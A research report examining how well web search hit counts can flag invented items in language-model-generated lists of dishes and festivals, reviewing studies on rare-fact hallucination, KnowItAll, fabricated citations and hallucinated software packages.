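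Popularity rankings are probably steady enough to separate famous items from obscure ones, but the case for using them to separate one obscure item from another is much weaker. SCALE's cut-off requires both kinds of comparison, in a mix that depends on how many well-known items are left in the list.

One advantage of the tail is that its items have few enough pages to count. The Language Log post argued that when Google returned fewer than about 700 results, it had probably tried to return every match in its index, so the post counted those results instead of using Google's estimates. "Tiger Woods" and "Barry Bonds" both had far too many results, so the post added irrelevant pairs of words, such as "cumin hammer", to bring each search below 700. Across five such pairs, "Tiger Woods" had between 1.4 and 4.2 times as many pages as "Barry Bonds", and 2.1 times as many on average.

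Thelwall's data are consistent with this for Google in 2007, when the number of results returned was close to the estimate up to about 1,000. For Davis's phrase, counting would have given 40 instead of 2,840,000. Counting takes more queries than reading the estimate (four for a dish with 40 results, if each query returns ten), but a program could do it for every item with a low estimate. It would also have to check the results for some high estimates to find those that are wrong by a factor of thousands.

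Repeating the queries would also help. Satoh and Yamana (2012), in *Hit Count Reliability*, noted that counts can vary unnaturally from day to day and developed a test of which to trust. In their evaluation with Google, 99.8% of the counts that the test accepted were reliable, and 74.3% of those it rejected were unreliable. About a quarter of the rejected counts were reliable, but rejecting them does little harm if it only means searching again.

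### What the end of Google's API means for repeating the work

Google's API closes on 1 January 2027, and Digital Matters' *Google Custom Search JSON API Ends January 1, 2027* (2026) still gave that date on 2 December. Google allows up to 10,000 paid queries a day, so someone who already had access in early December could search once for each of 60,900 candidates in seven days. They would have time to try two or three of the 72 versions of the query.

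This would not be an exact repeat of SCALE, because that would require the team's unpublished queries and the full list of candidates, including those the annotators rejected. Stepanyan and colleagues describe their public release as a sample of the data. If they kept the counts, they could still publish them, and other researchers could at least check the ranking against the annotators' verdicts. After the closure, nobody will be able to recover a lost count, because the same query on a successor service would search a different index at a later date.

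It is also unclear whether the successors will report a count. Google has not published prices for its whole-web replacement (heise online, *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers*). In 2026 it briefly published documentation for a service of this kind, apparently by accident, which described the output as "search result items, timing, and metadata" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Web Search Service API Documentation Removed*). The old API listed the estimated total under metadata, next to the search time, so the new service may include it too.

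Another option is to pay a company that collects Google's results pages. DataForSEO, one such company, says in *Can I get the total number of results from Google?* that its service returns the total Google shows for a query. This works only while Google shows a total, and Search Engine Roundtable reported that by late 2024 Google had begun testing results pages without one.

Other search companies are trying to fill the gap. *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft* (ten Houten, 2026) describes one European service. A different engine might work as well as a filter, or better, but it would have its own index and way of estimating totals. Thelwall's correlations suggest that two large engines can agree quite closely on single words, but someone would have to test whether they pick the same bottom 30% from a list of Armenian festivals before comparing new results with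 SCALE's.

heise online also mentions Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, as an alternative for some purposes, with the drawback that it is less current and less complete than Google's index. For a popularity score, being out of date matters less than it would for ordinary searches, since most dishes and festivals are older than the web. Being incomplete matters more, because it produces extra zeros in the tail. But a researcher who counts names in a fixed snapshot can publish the name of the snapshot along with the query, and anyone who still has a copy in ten years' time will get the same number.

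## Why would invented items score lower than real ones?

Two arguments support the long-tail hypothesis, and they are easy to confuse. First, nobody writes about a festival that doesn't exist, so a web search for its name should find few pages. Second, a language model learns less about things that its training text rarely mentions, so it makes more mistakes about them.

The web argument applies only to invented items, and it would work just as well on a list made up by a person. The argument about models also predicts mistakes about real things. A model whose training text contained two sentences about a Guatemalan festival may say it is Mexican, and the festival will probably score low too because it is obscure.

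The two arguments also support different cut-offs. The web argument gives a reason to suspect an item with few or no pages, but not to trust an item with 20,000 pages more than one with 2,000, since people evidently use both names. A rule like SCALE's, which always flags the bottom 30% of a list, also depends on the argument about models, unless those items all have almost no pages.

### A name that nobody has used

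The web argument works only if real names leave more traces than invented ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023) explain in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* why academic articles do. Even an uncited paper often appears on its authors' CVs and their institutions' websites, because authors want people to find their work, and in several indexes, because indexes compete to be complete. Publishers also want people to find their books, and most festivals need visitors, but a soup has no one to promote it, so the argument is probably weaker for dishes than for books.

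The difference can also be small in absolute terms. A real but obscure paper might appear on six web pages, and an invented one on none. Someone who read the search results would notice the difference, but an estimated count that is wrong by thousands would hide it.

### Models make more mistakes about rare things

Two studies from 2023 are the usual evidence for the argument about models. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often things appeared in a body of training text and compared the counts with models' answers to trivia questions. Mallen and colleagues used about 14,000 questions and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* sums up their shared finding as a strong correlation between how popular something is and how much a model knows about it. *WildHallucinations* (2024) extended the work to things without a Wikipedia page and found that models made more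 errors on them. Most of the items Gemini wrote for SCALE probably have no Wikipedia page either.

Newer models still show the pattern, to varying degrees. In both *The Chronicles of RiDiC* and *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), models wrote about real things, and another model checked each statement against reference pages. The table shows the percentage of statements that the pages supported, with the GPT-5 figures from *The Chronicles of RiDiC* and the rest from *Beyond Questions*.

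| Model and subject | Rare | In between | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 50% | 63% | 74% |
| GPT-5, natural disasters | 63% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5, car models | 63% | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4, mixed subjects | 76% | 75% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, mixed subjects | 51% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout, mixed subjects | 51% | 53% | 54% |

The two tests define "rare" differently, so GPT-5.4's gap of three points, compared with GPT-5's gaps of 14 to 25, may not mean that the model improved. GPT-5.4 did know less about rare things. Its answers covered 24% of the reference facts about them, compared with 39% for popular things. But it mostly dealt with this by writing less, which a model can't do if the user requires a list of 30 festivals.

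The checking method may also cause part of the gaps. Rare things have short Wikipedia pages, so a true statement about them is more likely to count as unsupported. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall. The storm's own page did not support this, but other Wikipedia pages did. When the checker could also use Wikipedia search results, GPT-5's gaps narrowed to between 8 and 14 points, though mainly because the scores for popular things fell.

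A second check in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* avoids this problem by comparing the river lengths that models gave with those in Wikidata. GPT-5's root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 51 km for popular rivers and 99 km for rare ones, even though popular rivers are generally longer. Wikidata is not always right, and once listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long instead of 156. Still, the lengths suggest that the gap is partly real.

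Neither test covers things as obscure as the entries in a list of village festivals would be. Both used only things with Wikipedia articles, and Giordano and Razniewski required articles of at least 2,000 characters. As a more extreme case, they also tested 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", and told the models to return an empty list for anything unknown. GPT-5.4 still wrote 213 statements about 22 of the 100, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 617 about 91.

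### Why rarity leads to errors

Recent models have often learned the rare facts they fail to recall, as Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and had it supply the rest. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions, unless they could first "think" by writing out intermediate steps.

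The share of facts these models had stored differed by only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts, but the share they could recall often differed by more than 25 points. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Thinking helped most with the hardest facts, including rare ones, so lists written with it may contain fewer errors among their least popular items.

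Calderon and colleagues also found that models do worse on questions that reverse the order of the source text. If an article mentions a band and then the club where it first played, "Which band first played at this club?" is harder than "Where did this band first play?" Requests for lists are probably harder for the same reason, though Calderon and colleagues did not test them. Articles about festivals usually name the festival before the country, while a request for Mexican festivals starts with the country.

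Models tend to be less certain about rare things, but their uncertainty can't fully replace the search engine because they can also be confident and wrong. *TailNLG* (2026) found that models have higher perplexity on rare entities, which means they predict them less well. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that small open models had given a probability of at least 95%. For questions about common things, the right answer was nearly always among the model's top hundred candidates for the first piece of the answer. For questions about rare things, the right answer's median position was 42nd in one model and 16th in another, and in the worse case more than a third of the right answers were outside the top hundred. An outside source might expose such errors even when the model's confidence doesn't.

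### Two studies that used Google's counts

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't count how often something appears in a commercial model's training text. Yang, Sun and Wan (2023) used Google's result count as a substitute in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*. They sorted Wikipedia entries into three groups by count, drew 100 from each group and had ChatGPT write a short article about each entry. Human annotators then checked the articles for errors.

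| Google results | Articles with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 | 40 of 100 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 24 of 100 |
| More than 1 million | 14 of 100 |

Checking only the 100 articles with the lowest counts would have found 40 of the 78 faulty ones, for a precision of 40% and a recall of 51%. Checking 100 articles at random would give an average precision of 26% and an average recall of 33%. The count was useful here, though nearly half of the faulty articles would have gone unchecked.

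The comparison is slightly circular, because Yang and colleagues counted an article as faulty if it contained a claim that nobody could verify, and things with few search results have fewer pages to check claims against. The "low" group also included things with tens of thousands of results, far more than the soup from the valley has.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, avoided the circularity. They had a model write about a subject and then write a second version of each sentence, and they looked for pairs that contradicted each other. At least one sentence in such a pair must be false, whatever the web contains. They measured a subject's popularity by the number of Google results for the exact phrase, although they did not present this as an estimate of training data. In a test on 100 subjects, ChatGPT contradicted itself at every level of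 popularity, but less often about the more popular subjects.

ChatGPT was also the judge in that test, and no human checked its judgments. Mündler and colleagues excluded subjects on which the models refused to give useful information, which probably removed some of the most obscure ones. Their method also misses falsehoods that a model repeats consistently. Even so, their result is good evidence that missing reference pages don't fully explain the link between low counts and errors.

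### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala give a mathematical reason to expect errors about rare facts. They start from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text contains ten statements about when festivals take place: five about a famous festival, three about a second one, and one about each of two village festivals. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, are about facts that appear only once. Turing's method therefore estimates a 20% probability that the next statement will be about a fact that hasn't appeared yet.

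A model that predicts text well has to give those new statements about 20% of its probability. It can't predict which of them are true, because the other statements don't determine when a village holds its festival. Far more of the plausible new statements are false than true, so nearly 20% of the statements the model generates will be false.

The argument covers only facts that follow no pattern, which Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts. It also assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that statements to which it assigns a certain probability appear about that often in real text.

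Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They define the singleton rate as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, *N*, which includes any where the response is "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

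where *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, *W* is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term depends heavily on the amount of data. It is about 1.5 points for 100 million examples and 12 points for a million, but 90 points for 10,000. The formula therefore guarantees almost nothing about a small subject such as Ghanaian clothing, although the reasoning behind it may still apply. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible one for large amounts of data.

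The guarantee applies to models after their first stage of training. Later training can make a model less calibrated and more accurate, and a model that answered only from a fixed database would make no such errors.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction with very simple models that chose each word or name using only the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. They found the same positive relationship in larger language models given extra training on biographies.

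The film models could only recombine names from their training data, so their errors wrongly combined real people and films. The equivalent error in a list would be a real item in the wrong place, such as a dish credited to the wrong country. The seen-once argument predicts both this kind of error and invented names, but a search for the dish's name alone would give a low score only if the dish were obscure.

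This explanation also has trouble accounting for the most famous invented items. Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of books and articles usually appear many times in training text, so a model has no statistical need to invent them. An invented title such as *Tidewater Dreams* must therefore have another cause. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title. A habit of guessing, which tests reward, could also contribute.

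Search counts can also differ from training counts because AI companies try to remove duplicate text before training. If 40 websites carry the same paragraph about a minor battle, Google may report 40 pages while the model trains on one copy. The battle would then pass the filter even though the model had little to learn from. Miao and Kearns found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%.

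### What happens when a user keeps asking for more

A user who wants a long list will often ask for more items and exclude the earlier answers, as the SCALE team did over ten rounds. This uses up the real items, but a model can invent an almost unlimited number of names. In a simplified case, suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to 30 well-known festivals, 25% to obscure real ones and 15% to invented names. Its first answer has a 15% chance of being invented. Once the user has excluded the 30 well-known festivals, 40% of the original probability is left, and the chance rises to 15/40, or 37.5%. After half of the obscure festivals have gone too, it is 15/27.5, or about 55%.

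This assumes that the model always supplies more items. It could reply that it knows of no others, though a request for exactly 30 more discourages that.

There seem to be no direct measurements of accuracy by round. In *Recall Them All*, the lower-ranked names that models gave were mostly wrong, which fits the pattern. Giordano and Razniewski tested something related by varying how many facts they suggested a model give about each subject. The suggestions ranged from 5–10 to 100–200 facts for popular subjects, and from one to 10–20 for obscure ones.

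| | Facts per subject | Supported | Contradicted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, smallest | 11 | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, largest | 56 | 49% | 14% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, smallest | 11 | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4, largest | 26 | 72% | 11% | 18% |

The reference pages supported a smaller share of the statements in longer answers, but the share they contradicted hardly changed. Nearly all of the drop in support came from statements that the pages neither confirmed nor contradicted. Some of these may be true but obscure, and others may be made up. Similarly, if a festival has no search results, a checker can't tell from that alone whether it is obscure or invented.

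Models would also need some ability to judge popularity to name famous items first. Jiang and Joshi (2023), in *CPopQA*, found weak signs of this in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They asked it to rank holidays by popularity in the United States and compared its rankings with how often American books mention each holiday. It picked the most popular of five holidays 62% of the time, against 20% for guessing. With two holidays, it was right 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Ranking holidays on request is also a different task from listing them.

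If models do list famous items first, asking for more produces later rounds with more invented names for a popularity filter to catch. But the real items in those rounds are obscure, so their scores are closer to those of the invented ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

### How much a low score changes the odds

Suppose that 10% of the items on a list are invented, and that 80% of the invented items have low scores but only 20% of the real ones do. These figures are assumptions, chosen to be fairly kind to the filter. A list of 1,000 items would divide up as follows:

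| | Invented | Real | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low score** | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| **High score** | 20 | 720 | 3% |

An item with a low score is more than ten times as likely to be invented as one with a high score. Someone who checked the 260 low-scoring items would find 80 of the 100 invented ones, but the other 180 low-scoring items are real.

Before the search, the odds that an item is invented are 1 to 9. An invented item is four times as likely as a real one to have a low score (80% against 20%), so a low score raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. For most low-scoring items to be invented, a low score would have to multiply the odds by more than nine. If 80% of invented items had low scores, fewer than 9% of real items could have them.

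The result therefore depends heavily on how many real items have low scores:

| Real items with low scores | Invented share of low scorers | Invented share of high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 40% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 13% | 5% |

SCALE's lists were probably some way below the first row, because the exclusion list had removed many of the famous items. For a poorly documented region, even 60% may be too low.

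The share of invented items in the whole list matters just as much. With the original 80% and 20%, if 2% of the list were invented, only 8% of the low scorers would be invented. If 40% of the list were invented, 73% of the low scorers would be. The same low score is therefore stronger evidence against a festival from a late round of requests than against one from the first, provided that later rounds contain more inventions and that the scores separate real from invented items equally well in both.

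## How well have web searches separated true from false items in other kinds of list?

There seem to be no published figures on how many invented dishes or festivals get low scores, or how many real ones do. Researchers have checked answers about cities, films, academic references and software packages, and searching worked well for some of these. But their searches were usually more specific than SCALE's probably were, and some researchers had an official list to check against.

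### KnowItAll and names in context

KnowItAll was a University of Washington program that compiled lists of cities, countries, US states, actors and films from the web. It searched for phrases like "cities such as" and extracted the capitalised names that followed. Etzioni, Cafarella and colleagues reported in *Web-Scale Information Extraction in KnowItAll* (2004) that it collected 54,753 facts in four days on a single machine. Many of the candidate names it extracted were wrong. For example, it listed East Coast as a city because of a sentence about concerts "throughout the East Coast and other cities".

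The program therefore tested each candidate by searching for the name alone and then for the name with a phrase typical of the category, such as "is a city". The score was

score = hits for the name and phrase together ÷ hits for the name alone

*Unsupervised Named-Entity Extraction from the Web* (Etzioni, Cafarella and colleagues, 2005), a longer paper on the system, gives the example of Fes, in Morocco. "Fes" had 446,000 hits and "Fes is a city" had 14, for a score of about 0.000031. This was above the phrase's cut-off of 0.000016, which the program had learned from examples of cities and other things. The cities in those examples passed the test about ten times as often as the other things, so passing multiplies the odds that Fes is a city by about ten.

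Fes passed three more tests, which multiplied the odds by 9, 9 and about 3.7. It failed one because "Fes and other towns" had no hits, which divided the odds by 5.5. Starting from even odds, the final odds are 540 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%.

East Coast had 1.7 million hits, nearly four times as many as Fes. "Cities East Coast" had 141 hits and "cities Fes" had 201, so the phrase made up a much smaller share of East Coast's hits than of Fes's. East Coast failed all five tests and ended up with a probability of 0.03%.

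SCALE's score was probably the denominator of this fraction, the number of hits for the name alone. Ranking by that number would put East Coast above Fes, so a human would check Fes first. In 2004, Etzioni and colleagues also tried the numerator alone, the number of hits for the name and phrase together. This favoured common names whether or not they were cities. For instance, "City of California" had more hits than "City of" followed by the names of many obscure but real cities. Dividing by the hits for the name alone gave better results overall.

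Dividing can give an item a low KnowItAll score if its name is also a common word. Normal is a city in Illinois, but its score is very low because most pages that contain "normal" have nothing to do with the city. A common word in a name can instead raise an item's popularity score, as it did for Freedom Park in CUBE.

### How many errors KnowItAll caught

To measure accuracy, Etzioni and colleagues compared the candidates with the Tipster Gazetteer, a list of place names, and the Internet Movie Database, and checked by hand those that were in neither. For cities, 98% of the names the program accepted were correct (precision), and it accepted 76% of all the correct candidates (recall). The table converts figures like these into precision and recall for finding bad items, counting every rejected name as flagged.

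| Category | Bad candidates | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 29% | 45% | 62% | 96% |
| Actors | 31% | 39% | 73% | 92% |
| Films | 51% | 64% | 67% | 85% |
| Countries | 65% | 61% | 93% | 88% |

Flagging 45% of the city candidates at random would have caught 45% of the bad ones, with a precision of 29%. KnowItAll did far better, although it flagged more of each list than SCALE did. Other cut-offs would give different figures.

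However, these results provide little evidence about invented items. KnowItAll took all its candidates from web pages, so most of the incorrect ones were real things in the wrong category, like East Coast. The wrong "countries" that it accepted with high confidence were nearly all groups of countries, such as NAFTA. The figures are good evidence that searching for a name in context can find misplaced items that a search for the name alone often misses.

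The program had more trouble with real but obscure items. With the most precise phrases, many real cities scored as low as one in 100,000. At that rate, a city mentioned on 3,000 pages would be expected to get 0.03 hits for the phrase, and would almost certainly fail the test. A soup mentioned on six pages would have no realistic chance of passing. Searching in context could therefore help check well-known items but do little for obscure ones.

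KnowItAll also stopped searching for names in a category once nearly all the new ones had low probabilities. This rule cut the number of proposed US states from 3,927 to 371, though there are only 50 states. For countries, continuing past that point raised the number of correct names from 194 to 387 but the number of wrong ones from 357 to 2,777. Someone who asks a language model for festivals 30 at a time could similarly check a few from each round and stop when most of those checked are bad.

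### Repetition as evidence

KnowItAll's tests needed several searches for each name. Downey, Etzioni and Soderland (2005), in *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*, used a signal that required less searching: the number of times a program extracts the same name from different pages. They modelled each extraction as drawing a ball from an urn, where each ball is labelled with a name. A correct name tends to be on more balls than a wrong one, so a name drawn repeatedly is probably correct.

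Drawing a name a given number of times is weaker evidence that it is correct when more balls have been drawn in total. In a simplified version of the model, suppose there are as many wrong names as correct ones, and a program draws each correct name four times on average and each wrong name once. If the draws are random, the odds that a name drawn *k* times is correct are 4^*k* × e^(−3) to 1. If the program reads twice as much text, the averages double to eight and two, and the odds become 4^*k* × e^(−6) to 1.

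| Times drawn | Chance correct | Chance correct with twice the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 44% | 4% |
| 3 | 76% | 14% |
| 5 | 98% | 72% |

Three appearances are good evidence that a name is correct in the smaller sample, but they are a reason for doubt in the larger one because a correct name would usually have appeared more often. Similarly, three web pages might be enough to suggest that a dish is real if it comes from a country with few websites, but too few for an American dish. This supports ranking items within each country, as SCALE does, instead of applying one minimum count to all of them.

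When it had labelled examples to learn from, the urn model did about as well as two standard machine-learning methods, support vector machines and logistic regression. But it couldn't show which of the names that appeared only once were more likely to be correct, because they all had the same count. Downey, Schoenmackers and Etzioni (2007) noted in *Sparse Information Extraction* that these names made up half of the extractions in the earlier study's data.

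They then tested several ranking methods on 361 pairs of names, such as a company and the city where it has its headquarters. The pairs were mostly rare; apart from the ten most frequent for each of four relations, none had been extracted more than twice. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of correct pairs for a random one, here 0.605 on average. Ranking by frequency scored 0.733, so counts still helped a little.

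Their own program, REALM, scored 0.851. It compared the words around a rare name with the words around common ones. For example, Ohio and Illinois occur in similar sentences, so "Pickerington, Ohio" resembles "Chicago, Illinois", and Pickerington is probably a city even if its name appears only once in the program's text. This method could help with a soup that only three pages describe, but not with one that no page mentions.

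The bottom 30% of a SCALE list may be mostly such items. If so, ranking them by count should give results closer to this modest improvement than to KnowItAll's figures for cities.

### Searching for the exact title of a reference

The best evidence on invented items comes from academic references. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labelled it invented if there were no results. By this test, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented, as were 59.6% of ChatGPT's and 76.7% of those from one of the Llama 2 models.

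Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with the Bing labels on all 100, and the other three each disagreed on one. The hand labels depended partly on web search, because each title came with a link to a Google search for it and the annotators were instructed to look at the results. The test therefore shows mainly that an automatic rule can replace a person who reads search results. People who judge academic papers this way are usually right, for the reasons Kalai and Vempala gave.

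Agrawal and colleagues also had an easier task than SCALE's. Their rule only checked whether a search returned any results, so the number of results didn't matter. Titles have a standard form and are long enough that an invented one rarely matches anything by accident. Dish names are often short and have several spellings, so the same rule would probably reject some real dishes.

Even for references, a title search checks only part of the item. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, includes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors, all prominent in the field. An exact-title search would find the paper and miss the error. Brit Bennett's *Hurricane Season* presents the same problem, and the solution is to check the title and author together.

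Some invented titles are very close to real ones. For example, GPT-4 listed *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, which doesn't exist, but *Introduction to Operations Research* does. Agrawal and colleagues found that Bing's quoted search did not require an exact match, and acknowledged that a title that shortens or extends a real one is hard to classify as real or invented.

### From search engines to bibliographic databases

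Agrawal and colleagues noted that curated indexes of publications would detect invented references more accurately than Bing. Several newer projects use them. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a tool that looks up references in three such indexes (Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex) and returns an answer within seconds.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two much larger studies. Topaz and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, checked about 97 million references with a standard identifier. They treated a reference as suspicious if its identifier belonged to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 147,000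 invented references appeared in four collections of papers in 2025.

Requiring two warning signs before flagging a citation reduces false alarms, because a wrong identifier can be a typing error and a missing title can belong to a real work that no database has indexed. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* warns about unindexed works in particular. They are the closest equivalent in this field to a soup made in only one village, which is real but may not show up in a web search.

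Smaller audits still produced many false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) covers 9,012 checkable references in 50 survey papers about AI. An automatic check verified all but 367 of them. Further investigation found that only 13 of those were bad, while four remained unresolved. Four of the 13 were probably fabricated, and nine were "chimeric", meaning they combined plausible or real details into a publication that doesn't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* reports a similar ratio, with 30 confirmed inventions among 464 candidates, but the standard of proof was deliberately high and some of the others may also have been invented.

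The check's precision in the AI survey papers was only about 4%, mainly because invented references were so rare. It failed to verify only about 4% of the genuine ones. If it failed to verify the same share of genuine titles in GPT-4's list from 2023, where nearly half the titles were invented, and flagged every invented title, its precision would be about 96%.

The results for references are therefore a poor guide to the precision of a popularity filter on a list of festivals, unless the two lists have similar error rates. The share of real items that a check wrongly flags is a better comparison. It was about 4% for references checked against databases that try to cover all academic publishing, and it would probably be much higher for festivals checked on the web.

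### Package names and official registries

Programmers often build on packages, which are software that others have published for reuse. Python packages are mostly on a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages on one called npm. Language models that write code sometimes refer to packages that don't exist, which anyone can check definitively by looking up the name in the registry.

In a study presented at the computer security conference USENIX Security in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these names each came from only one model.

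*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test with the same questions and five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so agreement between models does not prove that an item is real.

The error rates Churilov first reported were too high, even though registries are so reliable. Earlier versions of the paper compared names with saved lists of packages from 2025, and some packages were newer than the lists. In other cases the code was correct, but a package's name in code differed from its name in the registry. For example, Python programs import PyYAML as "yaml". When Churilov corrected for these naming differences and checked the live registries, every model's error rate fell by about a fifth. The new check counted a name as missing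 only if two lookup methods both failed in each of two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

The date also matters because somebody may register an invented name later. Churilov compared each package's creation date with when the model named it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), an earlier study of invented packages, collected release dates to determine which packages existed on any given day.

Registries can also catch real items that appear in the wrong list. *PackMonitor* (2026) counts a package name as hallucinated if it belongs to the wrong ecosystem, such as a JavaScript package in a Python program. Looking up the name in PyPI shows whether a Python programmer can install it from there, whereas a web search might find thousands of pages about the JavaScript package.

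### Why a register is better evidence than popularity

Looking up a name in PyPI shows whether the package exists, even if it has only ten users. A package's popularity may affect how likely a model is to know it, but after the lookup it adds no evidence that the package exists. A popularity score is useful only where such a lookup is impossible or impractical.

An item's absence from a register is better evidence that the item is invented in some registers than in others. Absence from PyPI is unusually strong evidence because a package has to be registered there to be installable by name. Bibliographic databases inevitably lack some real works, since a work can exist without being indexed. The Tipster Gazetteer lacked far more. Etzioni and colleagues extracted an estimated 78,157 correct city names from lists on web pages, and deleting every name absent from the Gazetteer would have removed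 57% of them.

If a reference work can omit that many cities, a complete register of dishes seems out of reach. A cook can create a dish without registering it, and a village can hold a festival for a century without anyone entering it in a database. Partial registers exist, such as the European Union's list of protected food names and governments' lists of public holidays and historic monuments. An entry in one of these is strong evidence that an item exists, but a missing entry is usually only weak evidence that it doesn't. Public holidays are an exception, because the official list is definitive.

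Wikidata is probably the closest thing to a general register of cultural items, but SCALE's exclusion list had kept Gemini from listing most of the items that Wikidata could confirm. The popularity filter had to sort the remaining items without the kind of check that a registry provides for packages or a database provides for references.

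## Which real things get low scores?

A real item gets a low popularity score when few web pages mention it, or when the pages exist but the search misses them. A better query can help only if there are pages to find.

### Things people know but rarely write about

Dabba Kali is a traditional children's game from northern Kerala, a state in southern India. Chokkapan S (2012), in *Wiki goes the oral citation way*, gave it as an example of something with no official source to cite, in print or on the web. Even in southern Kerala, many people may not know the game. Another example was a beer that women in Limpopo, South Africa, brew from marula fruit.

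The article was about a project by the researcher Achal Prabhala, whose team recorded villagers talking about such things so that Wikipedia articles could cite the recordings. Both examples therefore have some trace online. Undocumented things are hard to illustrate because anyone who writes about one puts its name on the web. A game that no researcher has come across would still score zero.

According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *People are Knowledge*, from the same project, the United Kingdom produced one book for every 372 people in 2005, South Africa one for every 7,869, and India one for more than 11,000. Northern Sotho, one of the project's languages, had about 5 million speakers and about 600 Wikipedia articles. These figures are old and mostly about books, but a country with few books about its villages probably has few web pages about them too. Some printed material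 is also hard to find because Indian and South African libraries often have no electronic index.

Scores for real things differ by subject as well as by country. Stepanyan and colleagues found food and clothing "scantily documented", and noted that both vary by region and change quickly. A fort has a fixed location and may have a ticket office with a website. I therefore expect more false alarms among dishes than among landmarks, even within one country.

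People may also write about an item where search engines can't read it, such as in a private chat group for a village or a family. There seem to be no figures on how many dishes or festivals appear only in such places, and an outsider would struggle to count them. Vaughan and Thelwall (2004) left password-protected sites out of their study, *Search Engine Coverage Bias*, because search engines could not get into them.

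### Pages that the search misses

The page about a dish may use a different name from the query. World Wide Dishes, a collection of 765 dishes from 106 countries, has names in 131 local languages. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three Nigerian dishes, adalu, úkwà and akìdì. In English all three are called "pottage", which in Nigeria is a broad category like soup or stew. WorldCuisines, a food dataset built from Wikipedia and related sites, has one entry for pottage, assigned to many countries, but ten for Italian stuffed pasta. A search for "adalu" would not find a page that calls the dish only "Nigerian pottage".

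In an English query, a name from another script has to be written in Latin letters. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, had to do this with Tamil and Malayalam names for objects such as the *Chundan Vallam*, a racing boat from Kerala. One image generator then drew unrelated things. This isn't evidence about search engines, which work differently, but a search for the Latin spelling could also miss most pages about the boat if they use Malayalam script or call it a "snake boat".

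Even common things have several spellings in Latin letters. Kannen and colleagues write "Biriyani" and "Lehanga Choli" in their paper on CUBE, but many other writers use "biryani" and "lehenga choli". *Aksharantar* (2022), a study of programs that convert Indian words between scripts, found that vowels caused the most errors and that some apparent errors were valid alternative spellings.

This can change a ranking a lot. Suppose a list has 300 dishes with counts spread evenly from 10 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so that each factor of ten covers 100 places. A dish with 400 pages, split equally among four spellings, would get a count of 100 under any one of them and rank about 60 places too low. If annotators check the bottom 90, they could end up checking a dish that belongs near the middle of the list.

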